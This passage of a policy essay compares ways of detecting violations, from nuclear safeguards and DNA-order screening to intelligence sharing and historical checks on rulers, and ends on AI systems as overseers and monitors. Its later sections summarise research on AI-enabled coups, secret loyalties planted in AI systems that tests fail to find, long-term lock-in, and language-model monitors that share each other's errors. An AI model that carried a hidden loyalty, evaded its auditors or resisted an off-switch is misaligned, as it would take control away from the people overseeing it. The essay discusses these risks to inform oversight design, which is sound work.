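|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1982 | Inspectors with special powers and a defector's help, 1991 | 9 years |
| North Korea | 1989 | Inspectors, from samples, 1992 | 3 years |
| Libya | Early 1980s | American and British intelligence, 2003 | 20 years |
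| Iran | 1985 | An exiled opposition group, 2002 | 17 years |
| Syria | 2001 | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | 6 years |

Iraq was the inspectors' worst failure. Throughout the 1980s they visited its declared reactors and found nothing missing, while Iraq worked on enrichment in other buildings, some at the same site. Foreign intelligence did little better. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than 20 sites. One reason both missed so much was that Iraq had chosen an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned as wasteful after the Second World War, and hardly anyone was looking for it. Inspectors did better in 1991 because Iraq had lost a war and had to admit them almost anywhere, and because a defector described the enrichment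 machines.

The agency's ordinary methods worked in North Korea. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a little plutonium once. Within months, chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs then pointed to two hidden waste sites. When the agency demanded to see them, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

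Libya bought most of its equipment from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch company. His network also supplied Iran and North Korea. It depended on safe havens, having parts made in Malaysia and shipping them through Dubai, where export controls were weak. American and British intelligence had informants in the network, and in October 2003 they arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later. The agencies might have stopped Khan much earlier. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands to leave Khan free so that it could follow him. If Lubbers was right, the CIA's wish to learn more allowed Khan to supply three countries.

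An Iranian exile group publicly named the enrichment site at Natanz, though Western intelligence services had probably been watching it already. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in September 2007 without consulting the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the time the agency's inspectors arrived nine months later, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, but the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the site had very likely held a reactor.

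Spies, defectors or exiles therefore played a part in every case except the first discovery in North Korea. An inspectorate working alone with the IAEA's ordinary powers would have missed most of these programmes. This is good evidence for using different methods of detection, but weaker evidence for having independent authorities, because a single overseer with both satellites and a right of entry could have combined the same clues.

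### What the Additional Protocol changed

The failure in Iraq led the agency to write the Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state may accept on top of its basic agreement. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors visit many more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for samples, since a few particles of uranium may show what happened in a room years ago. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains that only the two agreements together give the agency enough access to offer credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material.

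South Korea is a modest success for the protocol. In 2004, soon after accepting it, the government admitted that some of its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. In Iran, sampling settled a question about past nuclear work, but some 15 years too late to stop that work. Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and Israel publicly named a suspicious warehouse. The IAEA told its board in June 2025 that inspectors, after gaining access in 2019 and 2020, had found uranium particles at three undeclared places. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) assesses that the three were part of a secret, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

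States can also decline the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. Of the 190 states under safeguards in 2024, 137 had both agreements in force, and the IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the number for 2025 was again 75, and the agency was still evaluating another 63 states. It can't draw any conclusion about states that keep an outdated exemption for small quantities, which the board decided to revise more than 20 years ago. There were 15 such states in 2024, and the agency carried out more than 3,000 inspections that year (IAEA, 2025). Most of the states without a full conclusion are probably complying, but the agency can't yet distinguish them from a state that is cheating carefully.

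### Bombing the evidence

The worst gap in nuclear inspections in 2026 is in Iran, and military enforcement helped create it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the first strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. Iran has not said what became of its enriched uranium or let inspectors into the bombed sites since the first strikes.

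Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) puts the missing stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month, and by November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where that plant is.

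Iran says monitoring cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks. It also worries that what inspectors learn won't stay confidential, since the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. This worry is convenient for Iran, but it has some basis. In 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. An inspectorate that depends on governments for tips needs to show that it isn't spying for them, or suspected states will have a plausible excuse to keep it out.

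Legal measures have so far worked no better than force. The U.S. government declared in its *U.S. Statement* (2025) that earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran were back in effect, which Russia and China dispute. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA asked the Council for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Six weeks later the agency was still inspecting only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

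The strikes may well have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also ended the best source of knowledge about the uranium. When there are many authorities, nobody has to weigh the delay against the lost knowledge before acting.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of germ weapons but has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council. Russia did so in 2022 with allegations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted three to two, with ten abstentions, against its request for an investigation.

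The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme at about the time it signed. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, many in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States voiced its suspicions the next year, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Confirmation came ten years after the leak, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

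The Soviet Union watched its citizens about as closely as any state of its time, and the KGB kept its biological weapons programme secret. Strong domestic surveillance gave no protection because the government was the offender. Outsiders had a motive to expose the programme but no right to enter its buildings.

Inspectors might have helped. American and British experts who visited four Soviet sites in 1991 saw enough to strengthen their suspicions, even though their hosts had prepared for them. In Iraq, UN inspectors found that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 this forced the government to admit that it had made biological agents. But both cases took years, and the inspectors in Iraq had powers that no undefeated state has accepted. The United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention in 2001, arguing that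 it would expose legitimate secrets without catching cheats. In 2025, President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the convention. If governments handed over trade and laboratory records, an AI could read far more of them than any team of inspectors could.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse to supply the ingredients of a pathogen. They compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, before the American government issued its first guidance in 2010.

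Requirements are still few. The table combines the account of Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, with later news from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| Place | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science money must buy from certified suppliers; full force from October 2027 |
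| European Union | Proposed law for all suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance |
| New Zealand | Stalled bill |
| China and India | No national policy |

None of these places yet has a national law in force that covers every order. The American rule leaves out private buyers, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would have the Commerce Department regulate the market, but Congress had not passed it by November. European ministers held only a first debate on their own law in June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI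 for bioweapons* (2026) reports that British ministers were considering legislation in August.

The share of the gene synthesis industry that screens orders depends on whether one measures capacity or counts companies. In 2009 the IGSC announced, in *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, that five companies with about 80% of the world's capacity would screen their orders. The consortium has continued to use the 80% figure, but according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), nobody knows the true share of DNA that suppliers screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures could be right, since a few large companies do most of the business and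 some small ones may screen without advertising it. The share of capacity better indicates how many ordinary orders are screened, but the number of companies matters more against a determined offender, who can choose where to order.

DNA suppliers pay to check their customers, but almost all the benefit goes to other people. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI. Even the lower cost puts a supplier at a disadvantage against a competitor that spends nothing on checks, and Zakaria and colleagues note that suppliers with weak checks can also deliver faster. The spending looks worthwhile for society. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Large American suppliers have asked for a law that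 would bind their competitors too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a law could also entrench the largest companies, which find it easiest to comply.

IFP, an American think tank, disputes that this is a pure weakest-link problem. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for recovering stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. In IFP's model, screening brings almost no benefit when few suppliers take part, but the gains grow rapidly once more than 50% or 60% do. IFP therefore aims for 80% participation. It thinks mandates in a handful of places could achieve this, since the United States, China and the EU have about 70% of the suppliers of gene-length DNA.

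The argument applies to some extent even to people who don't fear prison, since an early arrest would also ruin their plan. But if 80% of suppliers screened orders and each caught 90% of the dangerous ones, a dangerous order placed with a random supplier would still have a 28% chance of getting through. The chance of an attack would be far lower, because records could help investigators find the buyer later and turning DNA into a weapon takes much more than getting it delivered. Still, screening at this level can only be one layer of protection among several. Nobody can check IFP's model against experience, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon.

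NTI explains that under the new American policy, screening tools will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. Those authorities will have to connect suspicious orders with each other, and American agencies have a mixed record of making such connections.

### Too little sharing in 2001, too much agreement in 2002

The CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda, had an American visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't put either man on a watchlist until late August 2001, and less than three weeks later they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. FBI offices in Phoenix and Minneapolis had meanwhile become suspicious of students at flight schools. The *9/11 Commission Report* (2004) lists ten such missed opportunities. It concludes that agencies failed to share what they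 knew, partly because they misunderstood the legal limits on doing so, and that nobody was in charge of the whole case.

Congress responded by combining 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. It later created a Director of National Intelligence and made the National Counterterrorism Center permanent by law, so that one body could see all the reports about terrorism. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker warned American diplomats that his son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, had become involved with extremists in Yemen. The warning reached the centre, where analysts could also see reports of a plot in Yemen that involved a Nigerian, but nobody connected the two. On Christmas Day Abdulmutallab boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb. It failed to explode properly, and passengers overpowered him. The White House review blamed a failure to understand information that agencies had already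 shared.

Wider sharing also increased the threat from insiders, as Sagan feared extra guards would. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army analyst in Iraq, leaked about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that the government had opened to many more users after 2001. The United States has had no attack as large as the one in 2001 since the mergers. But it also locked cockpit doors and fought al-Qaeda abroad, so it is hard to say how much the mergers contributed. AI might reduce the problem seen in 2009, when analysts had more reports than they could connect.

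The opposite failure came a year after the attacks, in October 2002, when the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

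Several agencies had agreed, but they had much less independent evidence than their number suggested. The claims about mobile germ laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not questioned directly. Analysts also remembered how much they had missed before 1991, and this contributed to the false alarm because many of them treated the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding things well.

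The State Department's intelligence bureau didn't accept the nuclear claim. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew most about centrifuges, thought that the aluminium tubes at the centre of the case were for rockets, but the majority view prevailed. The IAEA, which had its own access and methods, came closest to the truth. By 7 March 2003 it had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and shown that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The invasion began 13 days later, without the Security Council's approval. The IAEA's independent check had corrected the mistake in time, but nothing obliged the governments planning a war to accept its findings.

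### Violations that nobody found

Five nuclear cases are too few to estimate how often safeguards fail, and they are a biased sample because the table can't include programmes that nobody discovered. The known delays alone add up to 55 years of hidden work. That is an average of about 1.4 undetected programmes at any moment between 1970 and 2010, plus any that remain secret.

Failed attacks can also go unrecorded. In the summer of 1993 the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of its building in the Kameido district of Tokyo. It used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill. Residents complained about a foul smell and local officials took samples, but no laboratory tested them for anthrax until years after the sect had killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. If Aum had not become notorious, the attack would probably still be unknown, and counts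 of attempted biological attacks would omit it.

Successes are just as hard to count. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Safeguards are probably part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the expense of building a bomb, but there is no list of governments that considered cheating and decided against it.

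Detecting a violation often led to nothing. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, but it still tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the Council took no action. Libya did give up its programme, but eight years later Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons. An authority that wants offenders to surrender must be able to keep its promises to them, which is difficult for a loose group of governments whose members and interests change. A single overseer could make more consistent promises, but no one could force it to keep them.

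The nuclear regime has also had the advantage that nuclear weapons take a long time to build. Enriching uranium requires large buildings and years of work, so discovering a program several years after it starts may still leave time to act before the first bomb. Even the fastest discovery in the table took three years, which would be far too late to stop the release of a pathogen.

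## What political history shows about correcting those in power

The Soviet germ-weapons programme stayed hidden for so long partly because the state that ran it also ran the police. Governments have committed many of the worst crimes in their own territory, so political history gives some idea of how often enforcers cause severe harm and what has stopped them.

### When the state does the killing

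In *Death by Government*, the political scientist Rudolph Rummel (1994) estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, over four times as many as died in battle. Many scholars think his figures are too high, but states have killed far more people than terrorists.

*No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (Harff 2003) examined 126 civil wars, revolutions and regime collapses between 1955 and 1997. Thirty-five of these led to genocide or the mass murder of political opponents. Other things being equal, such killing was about three and a half times as likely under autocracies as under democracies. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat 2006) used data going back to 1820 and found that massacres were less likely at very high levels of democracy. But the risk did not fall steadily as countries became more democratic, so weak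 constraints on a ruler may not help much.

A strong enforcer can raise or lower the risk of severe harm. *To Kill or to Protect* (Colaresi and Carey, 2008) found that having large security forces was associated with a higher risk of genocide where the head of government faced few constraints, and a lower risk where the constraints were strong. The constraints may not explain the difference, because a ruler who is planning a massacre may remove them first.

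Harff's 35 cases come to a rate of about 0.6% per state per year, assuming an average of roughly 130 states. A world government with the same risk would have about a 45% chance of committing at least one such atrocity in a century. This estimate is crude, because the killings in Harff's study happened during upheavals that a secure world government might avoid, and a democratic one should be safer than average. But a world government's victims could be anywhere on Earth, which is the worst case of the single point of failure that Bostrom concedes.

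With 130 separate states, by contrast, mass killing begins somewhere roughly every 15 months, but most people live elsewhere. Outsiders can intervene, though they do so unreliably. Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in 1979, mainly because the regime had been attacking Vietnam. By then, at least 1.5 million Cambodians had died. The United Nations withdrew most of its peacekeepers from Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, which killed at least half a million people in about 100 days. A rebel army eventually stopped it.

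### Famine, elections and the press

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". Modern governments can nearly always prevent mass starvation by handing out food or paying people to work. In Sen's view, democratic governments do so because they learn about hunger from a free press and risk losing elections if they do nothing.

In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2007) tested this claim on data from 130 developing countries between 1972 and 2000. Nine of the 35 deadly famines in their data happened in democracies, so the claim is too strong, though most of the 35 killed fewer than 1,000 people. The last column of the table shows how much the averages depend on one disaster in each group, Sudan's in 1988 and Bangladesh's in 1974.

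| Government | Deadly famines | Average deaths | Average without the worst famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 9 | 43,000 | 17,000 |
| Autocracy | 26 | 82,000 | 25,000 |

The raw averages are therefore weak evidence, and North Korea's famine of the 1990s is missing for lack of data. But the statistical analysis, which also accounts for food aid and the share of people affected, supports the view that democracy reduces famine deaths. Plümper and Neumayer explain the exceptions by political incentives. Relief takes money or food from people who are not hungry, so a government may lose more votes by helping a small group than by neglecting it.

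Official records suggest between 50,000 and 175,000 extra deaths during the 1966–67 food crisis in the Indian state of Bihar, though the records are poor. The central government at first refused to help because it was on bad terms with the state government, even though the same party ran both. The state government would not declare a famine before an election. Most of the grain that eventually arrived came from the United States. Both governments responsible for relief had a reason to leave the problem to the other, but a third could still step in.

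The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* finds that most large famines since 1900 happened under heavy censorship. Few occurred in countries that had more freedom of expression than their regional average. Almost all the exceptions were in states too weak to respond, or struck a targeted minority, as in southern Sudan in 1988. Elections and newspapers protect people whose suffering matters to voters, so they might not protect digital minds, which might have no votes and few sympathisers.

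### Reports that could not change the policy

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and put its farmers into large communes. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts the deaths from the resulting famine at between 16.5 and 45 million. Death rates were higher in areas that grew more food per person. The paper's explanation is that the state set targets for how much grain to take and did not lower them when the harvest fell.

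Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, blame false reports for China's Great Famine. Local officials competed to please Mao, and 22 provinces overstated their 1958 grain harvests by between 13% and 308%. Even a vice-premier who allowed for exaggeration estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons, or 375 million in the worst case. The true figure was about 200 million. The government believed it had too much grain, so it cultivated less land and exported a record 4.16 million tons in 1959, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year.

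The Chinese government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal the shortage, and newspapers printed only successes. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the false figures, Mao purged him. China had many provincial authorities, but their leaders' careers all depended on the same superior, so competition between them made their reports less accurate.

It is less clear that Mao was ignorant of the famine. Fan and colleagues compare grain shipments controlled by Beijing with grain that provincial officials could return to hungry villages. The provinces were directing more grain to the worst-hit areas by 1959, but Beijing did not do so until 1961. Because Beijing had sent help after floods in 1954 and 1956, Fan and colleagues conclude that leaders there did not know about the hunger this time.

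The same pattern would appear if Beijing knew about the famine and did not act. In *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, Zhou (2016) cites an April 1958 report by the Communist Party's central office that described severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. That autumn Mao read a report of nearly 24,000 deaths around Luliang, in Yunnan province, called it "a good report" and said that the province had learned its lesson. The provincial leader responsible later became minister of public security. Local officials also seized letters of complaint, including one to Mao, and punished their writers. Hunger was not the only cause of death, and Zhou cites the historian Frank Dikötter's estimate that at least 3 million people died by torture or deliberate killing.

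Both accounts may be partly right, since the leaders could have known of many local famines and still misjudged the total. An AI overseer with its own satellites and sensors would have counted the grain better than Mao's officials. But if Zhou is right, better information would not have been enough, because nobody who had it could make Mao change his policies.

### How much depends on one ruler

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) estimates how much individual rulers affect economic growth by studying 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. Growth changed noticeably after the deaths of autocrats, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. A one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by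 about 1.5 percentage points.

Growth is a poor proxy for atrocities, and 57 deaths is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that unconstrained power makes outcomes more variable. A good autocrat may do better than a democracy, but people under a bad one may have to wait for the ruler to die, and an AI overseer would not die of old age. Jones and Olken's later study of assassination attempts, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), found that a move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after one survived an attempt.

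### Local tyranny

American history provides the strongest case against trusting local authorities. In 1860 the southern states held nearly four million people in slavery. Ending it took a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers, followed by a constitutional amendment. Federal troops then protected black voters until 1877, after which southern states gradually took the vote away from them. In Louisiana the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

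The federal government had the power to intervene throughout this period, but southern senators could usually stop Congress from using it, and they blocked one bill against lynching after another. Congress finally acted with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which let federal officials register voters directly and required places with a record of discrimination to get approval before changing their voting rules. Within two years, the share of eligible black people in Mississippi who were registered rose from about 7% to 60%.

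Local police were sometimes among the offenders. In 1964 a deputy sheriff in Neshoba County, Mississippi, helped members of the Ku Klux Klan murder three civil rights workers. The state brought no murder charges until 2005, but the FBI investigated and a federal jury convicted seven men of conspiracy in 1967. Overlapping state and federal authority worked in this case because the FBI had its own investigators and did not need the sheriff's permission.

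A federal constitution guarantees each level of government at least one area in which it can act on its own. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that the main beneficiaries of this guarantee in the United States had been white southerners, who used it to oppress black people. He concluded that anyone who disapproved of racism should disapprove of American federalism. He later valued federalism more, as a restraint on central government.

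But slaveholders also used central power. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials in free states to help return people who had escaped slavery. Some northern states obstructed the act, and many fugitives reached Canada, where American law did not apply. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that black Americans could not be citizens and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. A single national authority with no free states to resist it might have spread slavery across the country.

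Outsiders have sometimes paid heavily to stop cruelty that did them no harm. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2% of national income a year for 60 years. Britain had the world's strongest navy, but it still took decades to end the trade.

Future jurisdictions that allow the abuse of digital minds could resemble the slave states, with owners who profit from the abuse and a government that defends their right to it. The victims could be worse off in some ways than enslaved people, who could run away and describe what had happened to them, as Frederick Douglass did, because an owner could erase a digital mind's memory. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that welfare rights for AIs would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries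 that adopted them would be at a disadvantage to those that did not. It also predicts that such rules would be very difficult to verify and enforce.

A nested order could deal with this only if its minimum rules protected digital minds and the host state could not veto inspections. Otherwise the host state could block such protection, as the southern senators did.

The choice also depends on how likely the central authority is to be right. Suppose that digital minds can suffer, and that any authority has a 50% chance of recognising this. A single overseer would then have a 50% chance of protecting all of them and a 50% chance of protecting none. A hundred independent jurisdictions of equal size would protect half on average, so the expected number of victims is the same, but they would have almost no chance of preventing all the abuse. Some of them would almost certainly protect digital minds,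 though, and these could shelter victims, put pressure on the others and show that protection works. However, owners might move their programs to jurisdictions without protections, which would raise the number of victims.

Forethought proposes that rules about AI rights should expire unless lawmakers renew them, since nobody yet knows what the right rules are. This makes mistakes easier to fix, but it also gives people who profit from abuse a regular chance to end those protections.

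### More levels of government, more bribes?

Authorities can allow harm by law, as they did with slavery, but they can also fail because officials sell their decisions. Studies disagree about whether decentralisation reduces corruption. Fisman and Gatti compared 57 countries in *Decentralization and Corruption* and found less corruption where local and regional governments did a larger share of the public spending. When that share was one standard deviation higher, the country's corruption rating was typically 0.4 standard deviations better.

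Fan, Lin and Treisman (2008), in *Political decentralization and corruption*, used a survey of managers at more than 9,000 firms in 80 countries and found that firms reported more frequent bribery in countries with more levels of government. The chance that a firm never had to pay a bribe was 32 percentage points lower in a country with six levels than in one with two, other things being equal.

Suppose the largest bribe a firm would pay for a licence is spread evenly between 0 and 100 across firms. A single corrupt official who wants as much money as possible asks for 50, and half the firms pay. If two officials must both approve and each sets a price separately, each asks for 33, so the total rises to 67 and only a third of the firms pay. With six officials, the total is 86 and about 14% pay. Economists call this overgrazing, because each official ignores the damage to the others' income.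 If any one official could issue the licence, competition would push the bribe down, but this would also make it easier for a dangerous laboratory to buy a licence.

The two studies conflict partly because they measure different things. A country can have few levels of government and still let local authorities spend most of the money. Fan and colleagues also found that bribery was less frequent where local governments collected more revenue relative to the size of the economy, perhaps because officials then had a stake in local business. But they found that the local share of spending, which Fisman and Gatti measured, made no significant difference to how often firms paid bribes.

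They also measured corruption differently. Fisman and Gatti relied on ratings by experts and business people, who may judge a country by its reputation. Argentina and Macedonia had similar ratings in 2000, but Argentines were three and a half times as likely to say an official had wanted a bribe from them. The difference in measures isn't the whole explanation, because Treisman, in separate work on up to 166 countries, found that perceived corruption was also higher in countries with more levels of government. Ivanyna and Shah (2010), in *Decentralization (Localization) & Corruption*, measured how much power local governments really had. They found less corruption where local governments had more power, whichever measure of corruption they used.

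Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Corrupt rulers may create extra offices for their allies, and officials who take bribes may collect fewer taxes. Fan and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of levels of government when they looked only at richer countries. The results give some reason to avoid requiring six authorities to approve the same thing, but little evidence about whether six authorities could detect a rare crime better than one. The overlap between bank supervisors, which exposed lenient ratings, is more relevant to that question.

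### Fewer people who can refuse

All these rulers needed many people to obey them. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and nearly 190,000 informers, together about one in 60 East Germans. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed.

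Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. The head of a state or company could order AI soldiers and officials to be loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to find and that later systems inherit when AIs help design their successors. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into military computers or develop new weapons.

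The danger would continue after the coup. Past rulers also needed workers and taxpayers, who could strike or refuse to pay. Forethought warns that even democracies could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer depend on human labour. History may therefore make an AI overseer look safer than it would be, because past tyrants all depended on people who could refuse to help.

The proposed remedies would give AI systems some of soldiers' ability to refuse orders. The systems would have to follow the law and reject requests to help with a coup. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems could not compromise all their weapons, and several branches of government would oversee its use. These measures would do little good if the suppliers all built on the same model, or if one person could change every system's instructions.

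### Rule without an end

Death, quarrels over succession and gradual changes in belief have ended many regimes that nobody could overthrow. Mao's successors abandoned the communes within about a decade of his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AGI could remove these limits too. An institution could store a detailed record of its aims in many places and use error correction to repair damaged copies. It could then use AIs that pursue those aims and check each new generation of AIs against the record. Finnveden et al. think an institution strong enough to prevent any rebellion or invasion could probably keep to its aims for at least millions of years.

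To have an even chance of surviving a million years, a regime would have to keep its risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million per year. No human government has come close to that, so history provides no direct evidence that such stability is possible. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* counts lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's case that AI makes this century exceptionally important, and describes the blog's earlier discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". But a much shorter lock-in would still be terrible, since a cruel regime that lasted 1,000 years would outlive anyone now able to remember an alternative.

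Many authorities could also lock in a bad arrangement, for example by signing a permanent treaty that lets each state treat its digital minds as it likes. Forethought suggests expiry dates for all major new laws and institutions, not only those on AI rights, as Thomas Jefferson proposed for constitutions.

### Could an overseer be easier to correct than a ruler?

A defender of the single overseer can answer that Mao and the slaveholders are the wrong comparison, because a well-designed AI need not have relatives to enrich or rivals to fear. Auditors could also examine it in ways that have never been possible with a human ruler. Before giving it any power, they could test it on a million hypothetical cases, and they could change only the suspect's nationality in a case to see whether the verdict changed. They could keep exact copies of the system to examine after a mistake, and they could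 retrain it.

Forethought adds that AI with good moral character could improve the decisions of the people it advises, just as a president is better off with principled advisers than with yes-men. Such an overseer might have told Mao the truth or refused to return a fugitive slave.

This is a good argument for using AI in enforcement, including in the courts and inspectorates of a plural order, but a weaker one for giving a single AI the final say. An impartial overseer applies its rules consistently even when the rules are wrong. An impartial American judge in 1857 would still have sent fugitives back to slavery. Auditors and the overseer's internal checkers may also share its mistakes.

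An audit also has to lead to action. Reports of famine reached Beijing in 1958, but nobody could remove Mao. Auditors of an AI overseer would need an off-switch that the overseer did not control.

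## AI systems as watchers: tests and the record of 2025 and 2026

Somebody has to decide when to use such a switch, and after AGI they would probably rely on other AI systems to tell them what the overseer was doing. A polycentric order would need AI watchers too, perhaps one for each authority. Today's systems are weaker than the ones either arrangement would use, but researchers can already test whether two of them overlook the same things, and whether a group of them will accept losses to keep order. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

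### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Two accurate models usually agree simply because both are right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models agree beyond this. If *O* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, their similarity is

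(*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

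*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure: how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models from different companies also tended to make the same errors.

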